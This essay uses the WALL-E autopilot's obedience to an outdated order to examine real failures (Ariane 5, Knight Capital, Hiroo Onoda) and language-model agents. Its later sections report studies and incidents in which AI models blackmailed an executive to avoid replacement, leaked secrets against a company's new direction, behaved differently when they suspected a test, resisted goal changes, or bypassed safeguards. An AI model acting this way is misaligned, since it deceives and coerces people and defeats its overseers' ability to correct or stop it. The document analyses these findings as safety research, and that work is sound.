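In *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that Skynet, the films' villain, is a helpful introduction to the problem if people ignore the killer androids. In the backstory, humans give a computer network control of their defences, then get scared and try to shut it down, and it fights back. A viewer who remembers this understands why a machine might resist being shut down.

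AUTO can be used to support both Yglesias's view, since it fights to keep the controls, and Hawking's argument, since it does so because of a bad order. But a child could also conclude from the film that dangerous machines have red eyes. EVE is far better armed than AUTO and shoots at WALL-E almost as soon as it lands, yet audiences adore it, partly because it is white and rounded and giggles. A machine that looked and sounded like EVE would have been just as hard to persuade if it had been given A113.

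This disagreement is partly about what audiences learn, which researchers could test. They could ask people what makes an AI dangerous, show half of them *WALL-E*, and ask everyone again a month later. If those who had seen the film talked more about spite and less about instructions, that would give Hawking's side some support.

### The passengers' half of the film

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger with no villain. They argue that companies and governments look after people partly because they need them, such as when firms need workers and customers or states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, companies and governments will need people less and have less reason to treat them well.

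Each step can make sense to whoever takes it, because a firm that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't. Companies that no longer depend on workers can also use their wealth to change the law, which makes it harder for people to protect themselves by voting. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, even if no AI tries to seize power.

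The passengers' half of the film looks much more like this than AUTO's half, with its secret order and fight on the bridge. Stanton told Capone that he imagined technology taking care of everything people have to get up for, leaving them on a "perpetual vacation". When Capone described people who had come to a concert together and were all looking at their BlackBerrys, Stanton answered that this future was already happening. He also wanted McCrea to come across as unchallenged, not unintelligent. McCrea sees the problem himself during the standoff, when he complains that nobody on the ship has ever done anything.

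The passengers' decline doesn't depend on A113. If Forthright had never recorded the order, the Axiom would still have stayed in space under Operation Recolonize until a probe found a plant, and as far as McCrea knows, no probe had found one before 2805. The passengers could have spent the same 700 years in their chairs even with an autopilot that would have taken them home whenever they asked.

The conservative writer Rod Dreher comes close to this reading. He sees technology as the film's villain, though a complicated one, because the humans made themselves redundant by relying on it too much. He doesn't think the film is against machines, and the closing credits, which show people and robots rebuilding Earth together, support his view.

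But the Axiom differs from the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It has no rival ships, so nobody has to automate to keep up. Its robots feed and entertain the passengers for centuries and get nothing in return, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that such care would be at risk once people had nothing to offer. The film is also optimistic about recovery, since McCrea regains control by flipping one switch, and an economy that has stopped needing people has no such switch.

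Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, so that somebody notices when it declines. The Axiom's status report could have included the number of decisions the captain made that year. McCrea's total before EVE arrived might have been close to zero, while the first captain's would probably have been much higher. A captain who compared the two would have had reason to worry long before anyone found a plant.

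## Three real orders that outlived their reasons

Old instructions have also caused serious harm in the real world. One destroyed a rocket less than a minute after launch. Another cost a brokerage firm more than $460 million in a morning, and a third kept a Japanese soldier in the jungle for 28 years after his country surrendered.

The cases are easier to compare with AUTO's if we know what the order was, when its reason lapsed, what evidence of that was available, and who could cancel the order. The people who investigated these cases weren't writing about *WALL-E*, so the comparison is an interpretation of their findings.

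### Ariane 5: a countdown routine in flight

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software carried over from its predecessor, Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance units that measured its position and movement, one in use and the other running as a spare. Before launch, each unit had to align itself by working out which way was down and which way was north. The calculation assumed that the rocket was standing still, so its results were meaningless after liftoff.

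The order was to keep aligning for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode. This made sense on Ariane 4, whose units switched nine seconds before launch. If the countdown stopped just after that, the ground equipment needed time to take back control. A unit that had already stopped aligning would have needed at least 45 minutes to realign, and the rocket might have missed its launch window. The feature proved useful once, in 1989.

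Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the routine, so the reason for the order disappeared during design, years before the flight. The engineers kept the routine so that both rockets would have the same software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that worked. That was reasonable, since every change can introduce a mistake. But the rocket had changed, and the routine now received numbers that had never occurred on Ariane 4.

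The failure then went as follows:

1. While aligning, each unit calculated a figure called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. The unit first held this figure in a 64-bit format that has room for enormous numbers. It then converted the figure to a 16-bit whole number. Sixteen binary digits allow 65,536 combinations, which have to cover negative numbers as well, so the range runs only from −32,768 to 32,767.
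3. Suppose the figure reached 8,000 on Ariane 4 and grew in proportion to speed. On Ariane 5 it would reach 40,000, which doesn't fit. (These two values are invented, but the real figure also exceeded the limit.)
4. The programmers had protected some similar conversions against this error, but not this one, so the processor reported a fault.
5. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such fault. The spare did so 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the unit in use followed about 0.05 seconds later.
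6. The second unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had never happened. The force of the air then tore the boosters away, and the rocket destroyed itself as designed.

The alignment routine would have ended about ten seconds later. Unlike A113, this order had an expiry time, but it was based on Ariane 4's countdown, not on when Ariane 5 left the ground. An expiry time works better when it depends on the event that makes the order pointless, in this case lift-off. The Inquiry Board recommended switching the routine off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running no unneeded software in flight.

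The engineers knew the planned trajectory before the launch, but the project's partners had agreed to leave it out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The engineers had also identified seven variables that might cause this kind of fault, but they protected only four because they wanted to limit the processor's workload and believed the other three couldn't get too large. In 1992, they decided to test the complete system with a simulated guidance unit instead of the real one. According to the Inquiry Board, a ground test with realistic flight data would have exposed the problem.

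The partners could have removed the routine at any point during development, and nothing in the software would have prevented it. It was too late during the flight, because the rocket began to break up just over two seconds after the first unit shut down.

An outdated order only partly explains the Ariane 5 failure. The Inquiry Board attributes the loss of the mission less to the faulty conversion than to the decision to shut the processor down. The shutdown rule assumed that faults would be random hardware failures, which a spare can cover. But identical units share any design error, so a spare fails in the same way. The flight would probably have survived if the engineers had removed the routine, protected the conversion, or let the units carry on with their best estimate.

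### Knight Capital: the eighth server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost control of its trading software for 45 minutes. The SEC, the American securities regulator, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

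One of Knight's programs filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares as it went and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Power Peg bought them 100 at a time, it would stop after the tenth purchase.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting step earlier in the program, which broke Power Peg, but didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. If anything started Power Peg again, it would now keep buying after the tenth purchase. Unlike A113, which Forthright issued without a condition for ending, Power Peg had one and lost it during unrelated maintenance.

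In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that tells the software which function to run. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

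When the market opened on 1 August, the same flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and kept trading long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

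Knight knew it no longer had a reason to run Power Peg, because it had decided to stop using it nine years earlier. From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and no automatic control enforced it.

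Knight's staff could have deleted Power Peg at any time after 2003, and they had meant to do so that week. Once the trouble started, they tried to stop it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but the flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well.

McCrea knows which machine he has to stop, but it fights him. Knight's staff faced no such resistance, but they didn't know which instruction was causing the damage. They could still have disconnected the whole program from the market, much as McCrea flicks AUTO's switch without understanding how AUTO works. But the SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to do that. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first under a new rule on brokers' access to the market.

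### Hiroo Onoda: an order until somebody came back

In December 1944, the Japanese army sent Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer, to the small Philippine island of Lubang to lead the garrison there in guerrilla warfare (Damn Interesting, 2005). American troops landed two months later and overran the garrison. Onoda retreated into the hills with three other men.

*Final straggler* (Dash, 2015) quotes the last instructions Onoda received from a superior. He was not to kill himself, and he was to keep leading his men as long as he had even one. It might take three years or five, but "whatever happens, we'll come back for you." Like Buy n Large's plan for a five-year cruise, this estimate proved far too optimistic.

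The words Dash quotes from Onoda's order forbid only suicide, though Langbart (2023), in *Onoda of the Jungle*, describes the order as a ban on surrendering under any circumstances, which is how people usually remember it. According to h2g2's *No Surrender for Hiroo Ononda*, a retelling of Onoda's 1974 memoir, his training even allowed capture if he could use it to mislead the enemy. Onoda may have had other orders, but the famous one didn't forbid him to surrender once the war was over.

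The reason for his mission lapsed when Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945. Unlike AUTO, Onoda received a great deal of evidence about this, and he had an explanation for almost all of it:

| Evidence | Onoda's explanation |
|---|---|
| A leaflet with a Japanese general's order to surrender, October 1945 | It cited a kind of imperial order he had never heard of, so it was a fake |
| Appeals over loudspeakers, after one of his men gave himself up | The Japanese sounded like a clumsy translation |
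| Japanese-language radio broadcasts | The war couldn't end while any Japanese citizen was alive, so it must still be going on |
| His brother and sister calling to him from a helicopter, after October 1972 | The voices were real, but the search was cover for Japanese intelligence |
| Newspaper reports of a comrade's death | They left out a lucky belt the man wore, so the Americans had doctored them |

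All of these come from h2g2's retelling. In a publisher's extract from *Au nom du Japon* (La Manufacture de livres), Onoda and his last companion, Kinshichi Kozuka, admire how skillfully the Americans must be editing the radio broadcasts almost live.

Onoda's suspicion was reasonable at first. The enemy was dropping the leaflets, and an officer who obeyed them would be easy to defeat. The Independent quotes him as later saying that the leaflets were full of mistakes, which made him suspect an American plot. By 1972, however, such a plot would have had to include newspapers, radio stations and his own family.

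Bayes' rule shows how a person can hear so much news and learn nothing from it. Suppose that in 1945 Onoda thought there was a 1% chance that the war was over, or odds of 1 to 99. If each piece of news was twice as likely to reach him in peacetime as in wartime, each would double the odds. After seven pieces they would be 128 to 99, a chance of about 56%. But if he expected the Americans to fake such news for as long as the war lasted, each piece was just as likely in wartime, and the odds would stay at 1 to 99 after seven pieces or seven hundred. (The numbers are invented. The first calculation also treats the pieces as independent, which seven leaflets from one printer are not.)

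In February 1974, Norio Suzuki, a young Japanese traveller, came to Lubang alone to look for Onoda and brought the news that finally moved him. Onoda noticed that Suzuki spoke polite Japanese and wore thick socks with his sandals, which no islander would do. This made Suzuki an unlikely American agent, but Onoda still believed almost nothing he said about the war. Onoda said he would stop fighting only if an order relieved him of his duty, according to a newspaper summary quoted by the radio station WILL.

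Suzuki went home, and the government found Onoda's former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who was now a bookseller. Onoda had already read about the shop in a newspaper and concluded that Taniguchi must be working undercover, since otherwise he would have sent new orders. On 9 March, Taniguchi put on his old uniform and read out the order to surrender, and Onoda obeyed.

Officers other than Taniguchi could cancel the order. Onoda's superiors had done so in 1945, and the first leaflet carried the signature of a general, who far outranked a major. Onoda accepted that a general could end his mission but didn't believe that this one had. By 1974 the Imperial Army no longer existed, so Taniguchi had no more legal power to command him than Suzuki did. Onoda believed Taniguchi because he knew his face, which nobody could forge.

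If the army had agreed on a password with Onoda before he went into the hills, a leaflet that included it might have ended his war in October 1945. The enemy could have forced a captured officer to reveal the password, so the army would have had to weigh that risk against the risk of never being able to recall Onoda. Luckily, Taniguchi was still alive. If he had died in 1960, it isn't clear whom Onoda would have believed.

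### Did Onoda really not know?

Dash puts the toll of Onoda's persistence on Lubang at 30 islanders killed and 100 wounded over three decades. An article on HistoryNet names some of the dead, including Emelio Viaña, a farmer whom one of the Japanese soldiers shot in March 1961 during a lunch break with his two young sons. The article draws on research by the filmmaker Mia Stewart, Viaña's great-niece, who found that Onoda's memoir omits such killings.

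Some also doubt that he sincerely believed the war was still on. Tsuda Shin, who ghostwrote the memoir, later published a book about his misgivings. Searching for Onoda's *An Imaginary Hero*, a page raising money for an English edition, quotes Tsuda calling Onoda's explanations "full of contradictions". Tsuda's son claims that Onoda told him he had known the war was over. The page isn't neutral, since it also promotes Stewart's documentary, but a ghostwriter has little to gain from discrediting his own bestseller.

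Onoda may have had other motives. Shoichi Yokoi, a Japanese sergeant who hid on Guam until 1972, admitted that he had known since 1952 that the war was over. He stayed hidden because he feared the army would try him as a deserter and execute him. Onoda had killed civilians, so he had at least as much to fear from surrendering. The historian Beatrice Trefalt suggests in The Buzz's *Onoda, The Man Who Refused To Surrender* that Onoda may have found it easier to convince himself that he didn't know the war was over.

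AUTO raises the same suspicion, that the order might be a cover for some other motive. Onoda gave up his rifle when his commander told him to, which is some evidence against that suspicion in his case. But he might have done the same if he had known for years that the war was over and was waiting for an honourable way out. AUTO never gets an order from a superior that would test it in this way.

### How closely each case matches AUTO's

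| | Ariane 5 | Knight Capital | Onoda | AUTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the order? | Keep aligning for 50 seconds | Keep trading until the customer's order is full | Keep leading your men until we come back | Do not return to Earth |
| When did its reason lapse? | When Ariane 5 got a new launch sequence | 2003 | August 1945 | Unknown, but apparently by 2805 |
| What evidence was available? | The planned trajectory | Knight's own decision, 97 e-mails, a growing position | Leaflets, newspapers, radio, relatives | One living plant |
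| Who could cancel it? | The project's partners, before launch | Knight's staff, at any time | His superiors, if he believed the message was real | Nobody whom AUTO recognises |
| What happened when people tried? | Nobody tried | They removed the wrong code | He hid and fought, then obeyed Taniguchi | It lied, locked up the captain and fought |

Like AUTO's order, Ariane 5's alignment software remained in use under conditions its writers had not anticipated. Nothing in the guidance software represented what alignment was for, so it kept running after the rocket had taken off. The case also involved a milder version of A113's secrecy. The engineers' reason for leaving the conversion unprotected didn't appear in the source code, and the Inquiry Board found that the volume of paperwork had unintentionally hidden it from outside reviewers. The Axiom's captains couldn't question A113 either, because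 Forthright had deliberately hidden it from them.

The Knight Capital case most resembles the Axiom's long quiet period. Power Peg sat dormant on the servers for nine years, just as A113 has no visible effect until a probe brings back a plant. In both cases, one signal then triggers two incompatible instructions because an earlier change didn't reach the whole system. Knight's update missed a server, and Forthright's cancellation never reached the holo-detector or the probes.

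Knight and the Ariane programme either failed to notice that an instruction needed correcting or couldn't find it in time, but nobody there resisted correcting it. The useful remedies for such failures are routine, such as deleting old code, having a second person check an update and testing old parts under new conditions. These would not have helped McCrea get past AUTO, because AUTO resisted correction.

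Onoda is the only one of the three who fought to keep carrying out his order, and he had a clear idea of what it was for. That makes him a better match for AUTO's conduct, but he and AUTO treat evidence differently. Onoda agreed that the end of the war would end his mission but disputed that the war had ended, and better evidence eventually persuaded him. AUTO doesn't dispute that the plant is real, but calls it irrelevant because AUTO's order doesn't depend on the state of the Earth.

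These cases probably make old instructions look more dangerous than they usually are, because people investigate disasters and write books about soldiers who hold out for decades. Ariane 4 ran the same pointless routine after lift-off on flight after flight without harm. The old instruction led to disaster when something else changed, such as the rocket's speed or the meaning of a flag. That is a good reason to review old instructions whenever their circumstances change, as well as at fixed intervals.

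AUTO lies to the captain it calls "sir" to protect its order from him, and nothing in the three cases matches this. The guidance units reported their own failure, and Knight's system sent out 97 messages that named Power Peg. Onoda hid from search parties he took for the enemy, but when he recognised his commander, he stood to attention and listened.

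## Language-model agents given old or conflicting instructions

A language-model agent is a program that uses an AI model such as GPT or Claude to work through a task in many steps, which may include reading files, sending e-mails and buying things. It takes instructions in ordinary language, so anyone can give it an order as careless as Forthright's. Whether it behaves like AUTO depends on the rules its developer wants it to follow and how closely it follows them.

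### Whose instruction wins

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document that sets out the company's rules for its models, sorts instructions into five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System instructions from OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and a model can drop them if the context suggests that the user would want it to. Web pages and tool results carry no authority of their own.

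A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If a user asks for answers in German on Monday and in French on Tuesday, the model should switch to French. If the developer has insisted on German, the model should keep answering in German despite the user's request. An old instruction also lapses if a later one changes the context and makes it irrelevant. When this is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to consider how much time has passed and to assume that the earlier context still matters if that is plausible.

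OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the two versions and finds the chain of command essentially unchanged.

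In one of the new examples, a user has given the model a standing order to stop them from buying sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask a simple question, then make the purchase if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask at all. A literal reading of the instruction would cover the cupcakes, but buying them for a class isn't the impulse buying the user wanted to prevent.

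Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, by giving an early instruction that is at least difficult to override later. That seems fair for an instruction about sweets, but A113 is a harder case because Forthright used it to bind other people.

OpenAI also wants agents to agree on limits with the user before acting. In an example that Clubic reports, an agent booking a business trip to London first proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours. It must not exceed either, even if that would help the user. OpenAI had already asked in 2025 for a shutdown timer or something similar, which A113 lacks, so that an agent's work stops by default unless somebody with authority extends it.

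Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own document a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users. Their instructions take precedence in that order, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*. But *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives users some protection from operators. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not direct Claude to work against them, and Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why.

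Anthropic also considers principals who are absent or illegitimate. If Claude notices that no human knows a process is still running, it can bring the work to an orderly close or seek someone's attention before going on. If it has strong evidence that its chain of command has been compromised, for example because thieves have stolen the model, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it shouldn't deceive people or resist shutdown.

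### The A113 standoff under both sets of rules

Suppose AUTO follows the Model Spec, with Buy n Large as the developer and McCrea as a user. Forthright's order then outranks the captain's. McCrea gives his order almost 700 years later, but a newer instruction from a lower level can't replace an older one from a higher level. The plant can't cancel Forthright's order either, because it is evidence and not an instruction. AUTO may therefore refuse to fly home if only rank is considered.

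OpenAI's rules about intent make this less certain. Models should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and Forthright said he gave the order because Earth was toxic. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns models against privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. The rules therefore don't clearly permit AUTO to cancel the order on Forthright's behalf. They do require it to tell McCrea that the reason for the order may no longer hold, and to look for somebody who can decide whether to cancel it.

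That person might be McCrea. If the captain inherits the company's authority once the company is gone, his order has the same rank as A113 and, because it is later, replaces it immediately. The ranking doesn't determine whether he inherits that authority. A developer using the Model Spec would still have to say who takes the developer's place, as Forthright should have done for the company.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude would allow AUTO to object to going home, but would limit how. *Deconstruct* (2026), a critique of the constitution's human metaphors, quotes the relevant passage, under which Claude can behave "like a conscientious objector" towards its legitimate principals but shouldn't use illegitimate means to stop them. An autopilot that followed this rule could decline to set the course and leave McCrea to steer.

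| What AUTO does | Under OpenAI's rules | Under Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to fly home | Allowed on rank alone, if the captain is only a user | Allowed as an open objection |
| Withholds the reason | Allowed, if the order is confidential | Allowed, if it admits what it won't do |
| Blames EVE's memory | Forbidden as dishonest | Forbidden as dishonest |
| Has GO-4 take the plant | Forbidden, since delegating doesn't get round a restriction | Forbidden as sabotage |
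| Locks up the captain and fights for the wheel | Forbidden, since it must support correction and shutdown | Forbidden as resistance to oversight |

At the lift, AUTO says that they can't go home and that the reason is classified. This answer is close to what Anthropic wants. AUTO's claim that morning that the probe was faulty breaks both companies' rules.

A113 also looks improper from the start. Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, the people in charge are accountable, and they act openly. A113 does badly on all three. An autopilot trained on these rules might have agreed in 2110 to stay away from Earth but refused to take control of everything.

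Neither company asks for an autopilot that takes people back to Earth based on its own judgment of what is best for humanity. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants the models to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result.

These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The standoff on the Axiom would be a difficult case.

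### The trader that had to change its goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models run a simulated investment fund to study goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then traded for a series of simulated quarters, choosing among stocks that served one goal but worked against the other.

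In the first test, news articles and e-mails pushed the model towards the other goal, but none contained an order to change. The drift score compares how the model spent its budget with and without this pressure. A model that put 80% into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instructions called the goal the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the alternative.

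This is almost the opposite of AUTO's failure. No argument persuaded AUTO, so it would have scored close to zero, which counts as a success.

The second test is more relevant to an outdated order. The model first had to make profits as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions. Once the fund reached a certain size, the model had to notice and switch to cutting emissions. It then had ten quarters to sell the old stocks and buy cleaner ones.

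Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well even after 64 quarters of pursuing profits. Its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs that required it to switch goals, with and without pressure from e-mails and news. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones, so their holdings still partly reflected the old goal.

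Arike and colleagues then tested whether models lost track of an instruction simply because it came so long ago. They replaced the profit-making period with meaningless text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with random strings, models that saw more of these examples drifted more. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

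These trading agents kept pursuing an old goal, but mainly out of something like habit. Their instructions specified when to stop, and several continued past that point, whereas AUTO's instructions include no stopping point. In this respect the traders are more like the passengers, who stay in their chairs out of habit.

### Newer models and rewritten orders

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models. Under pressure from e-mails and news, all of the newer models kept to the goal of making profits throughout 30 quarters, with only minor fluctuations. The older GPT-4o mini was the only model that drifted.

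The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, although both had resisted the same pressure when they started from scratch. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The Axiom's captains may have had a similar problem, since each one took over from a captain who did very little.

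Menon and colleagues also ran two tests with conflicting instructions. In one, they had a model pursue profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote its original instructions, without announcing the change, to call for lower emissions. The model could see the new instructions above a long record of itself pursuing profits. In the other test, the original instructions called for profits, but a user's message immediately after them called for lower emissions.

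| Model | After the researchers rewrote its instructions | When the user contradicted its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Switched to the new goal | Kept the original goal in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Switched to the new goal | Usually followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Usually kept the old goal | Often kept the original goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Usually kept the old goal | Usually followed the user |
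| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually switched to the new goal | Kept the original goal more often than the standard version |

The oddest results came from the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually kept following an order that no longer existed but gave up its current order when a user asked. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that failed the first test missed the change or noticed it and preferred to continue. If they missed it, announcing the change may be enough to fix the problem.

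GPT-5.1 comes closest to what a developer would want. It obeyed the higher authority when a user disagreed, and followed a new order when that authority issued one. It might still have refused McCrea, because nobody in the film rewrites AUTO's instructions.

Unclear instructions also led to behavior that looked like disobedience. GPT-5-mini left part of the fund in the wrong stocks until the researchers stated explicitly that the goal applied to stocks it already held. After that, it followed the goal consistently.

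In a simulated emergency room, models were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The administration sent messages urging them to go by medical need instead. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, so one who waited five steps had about a 33% chance of surviving (0.8⁵). Most of the newer models generally kept putting insured patients first.

The study counts this as low drift because it measures whether a model keeps to the goal in its instructions. AUTO would score very well by that measure. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. This is the result most like AUTO calling the plant irrelevant, though the patients weren't real and the models may have detected that.

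None of these experiments reproduces AUTO's situation exactly. A closer test would give an agent an order and the reason for it, then let evidence build up that the reason no longer applied, without anyone cancelling the order. The researchers would record whether the agent carried on silently, stopped, or told somebody. An agent that told somebody would pass, even if it kept obeying while it waited for an answer. The researchers could also run the test with a note saved in the agent's memory from an earlier job, to see whether it checks old information before relying on it.

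### When the company changes direction

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies where they could read and send e-mails. Some models learned that an executive planned to replace them, others had a goal that conflicted with the company's new strategy, and some had both problems.

In the best-known version, the model faced both problems and also discovered that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

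Another version is more useful for understanding AUTO because nobody threatened to replace the model. The model had instructions to advance American interests, but the company had since adopted a conflicting strategy. The model could leak confidential documents to a competitor that shared its original goal. Every model tested did so at least some of the time.

This resembles the standoff fairly closely. The people in charge had changed direction, but nobody had changed the agent's instructions, and some agents secretly worked against those people to protect the original goal. Those agents were dishonest, as Autopilot was, while the rocket, the trading program and Onoda were not. Anthropic's study, excerpted in an appendix to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not to confusion.

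However, the researchers designed these situations to see whether harmful behaviour was possible. They gave the models easy access to a damaging secret or a willing competitor, and few good ways to protect their goal. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an ordinary office agent would do the same. When the study came out, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was a test. The results are hard to interpret because a model might play along with an obvious fiction, or behave well because it thinks someone is watching.

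Anthropic has since reported that its newer Claude models no longer resort to blackmail in these scenarios. That is encouraging, but the scenarios have been public since 2025, and a model that recognises a famous test may behave better in it than elsewhere. New scenarios would give stronger evidence, particularly if they included an old goal that somebody had openly cancelled.

### Agents that go beyond their orders

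In 2026, developers reported several incidents in which agents did things no one had authorised. CNA reports that OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA describes the case as an example of advanced models breaking rules or bypassing safeguards while pursuing the goals people have given them.

Unlike Autopilot, these agents had recent tasks, and the people who set those tasks could still answer questions. The problem was how the agents pursued the tasks and where they went to do it. A yearly review would have caught A113, but it can't stop an agent that leaves its permitted area within hours of starting. Stopping such an agent requires firm limits on what it can reach and someone watching it.

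AUTO shares part of this failure, since nobody ordered the theft or the lie. But it was ordered to take control of everything, so it is hard to say where its authority ended. The agents in these incidents crossed clearer limits.

OpenAI addresses this kind of behaviour in the new Model Spec. In an example from Clubic, a user asks the model to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must admit that it has failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay, rather than invent a death in the family.

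Under another rule, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it strange that OpenAI mentions only side effects, since the direct effects could be just as real. He also regrets that OpenAI has moved its general rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

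Pushing agents to avoid one failure could make the other more likely. An agent that treats its instructions as open to interpretation can recognise that an old order no longer makes sense, but it can also wrongly persuade itself that a limit doesn't apply today. An agent that never departs from its instructions avoids that mistake but is prone to following outdated orders. An agent can avoid both mistakes by asking a person, as long as there is somebody to ask and it stops while it waits for an answer.

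### A few hours instead of 695 years

Today's agents rarely work on one order for long. The longest trading runs in Arike and colleagues' study came to a little over 100,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel. Agents now take on much longer jobs, but these still usually last hours or days. The person who gave the order is normally alive, employed and able to change it.

The rules change quickly too. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) dates the previous version of the Model Spec to 18 August, about ten weeks before the latest one. Developers also keep replacing the models. An order for an AI agent is therefore more likely to become outdated in a saved preference, a scheduled task or instructions that a company copies from one model to the next. Each new model would receive the old order without the reason for it.

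The other difference is that a language model doesn't get all its goals from instructions. As far as the film shows, Forthright's order is enough to explain AUTO's goals. A developer trains a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless before any customer gives it a task, and this training affects which orders it follows. Arike and colleagues found that messages influenced their traders most when they appealed to these values, for example by explaining how a change of strategy would help pension funds, and that blunt demands worked less well.

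McCrea might therefore have had more luck with a language model than with AUTO. He could have told it that the passengers were losing the ability to walk and that going home would help them. But someone could also have persuaded it with a false story about the passengers, even in 2110, when Earth's air may still have been poisonous.

Training can also leave a model with goals that nobody wrote down. Arike and colleagues tested only goals stated in the instructions, but they cite earlier work in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. McCrea could find out what order AUTO was following by making it play the recording, but there is no such record of a goal that a model picked up in training.
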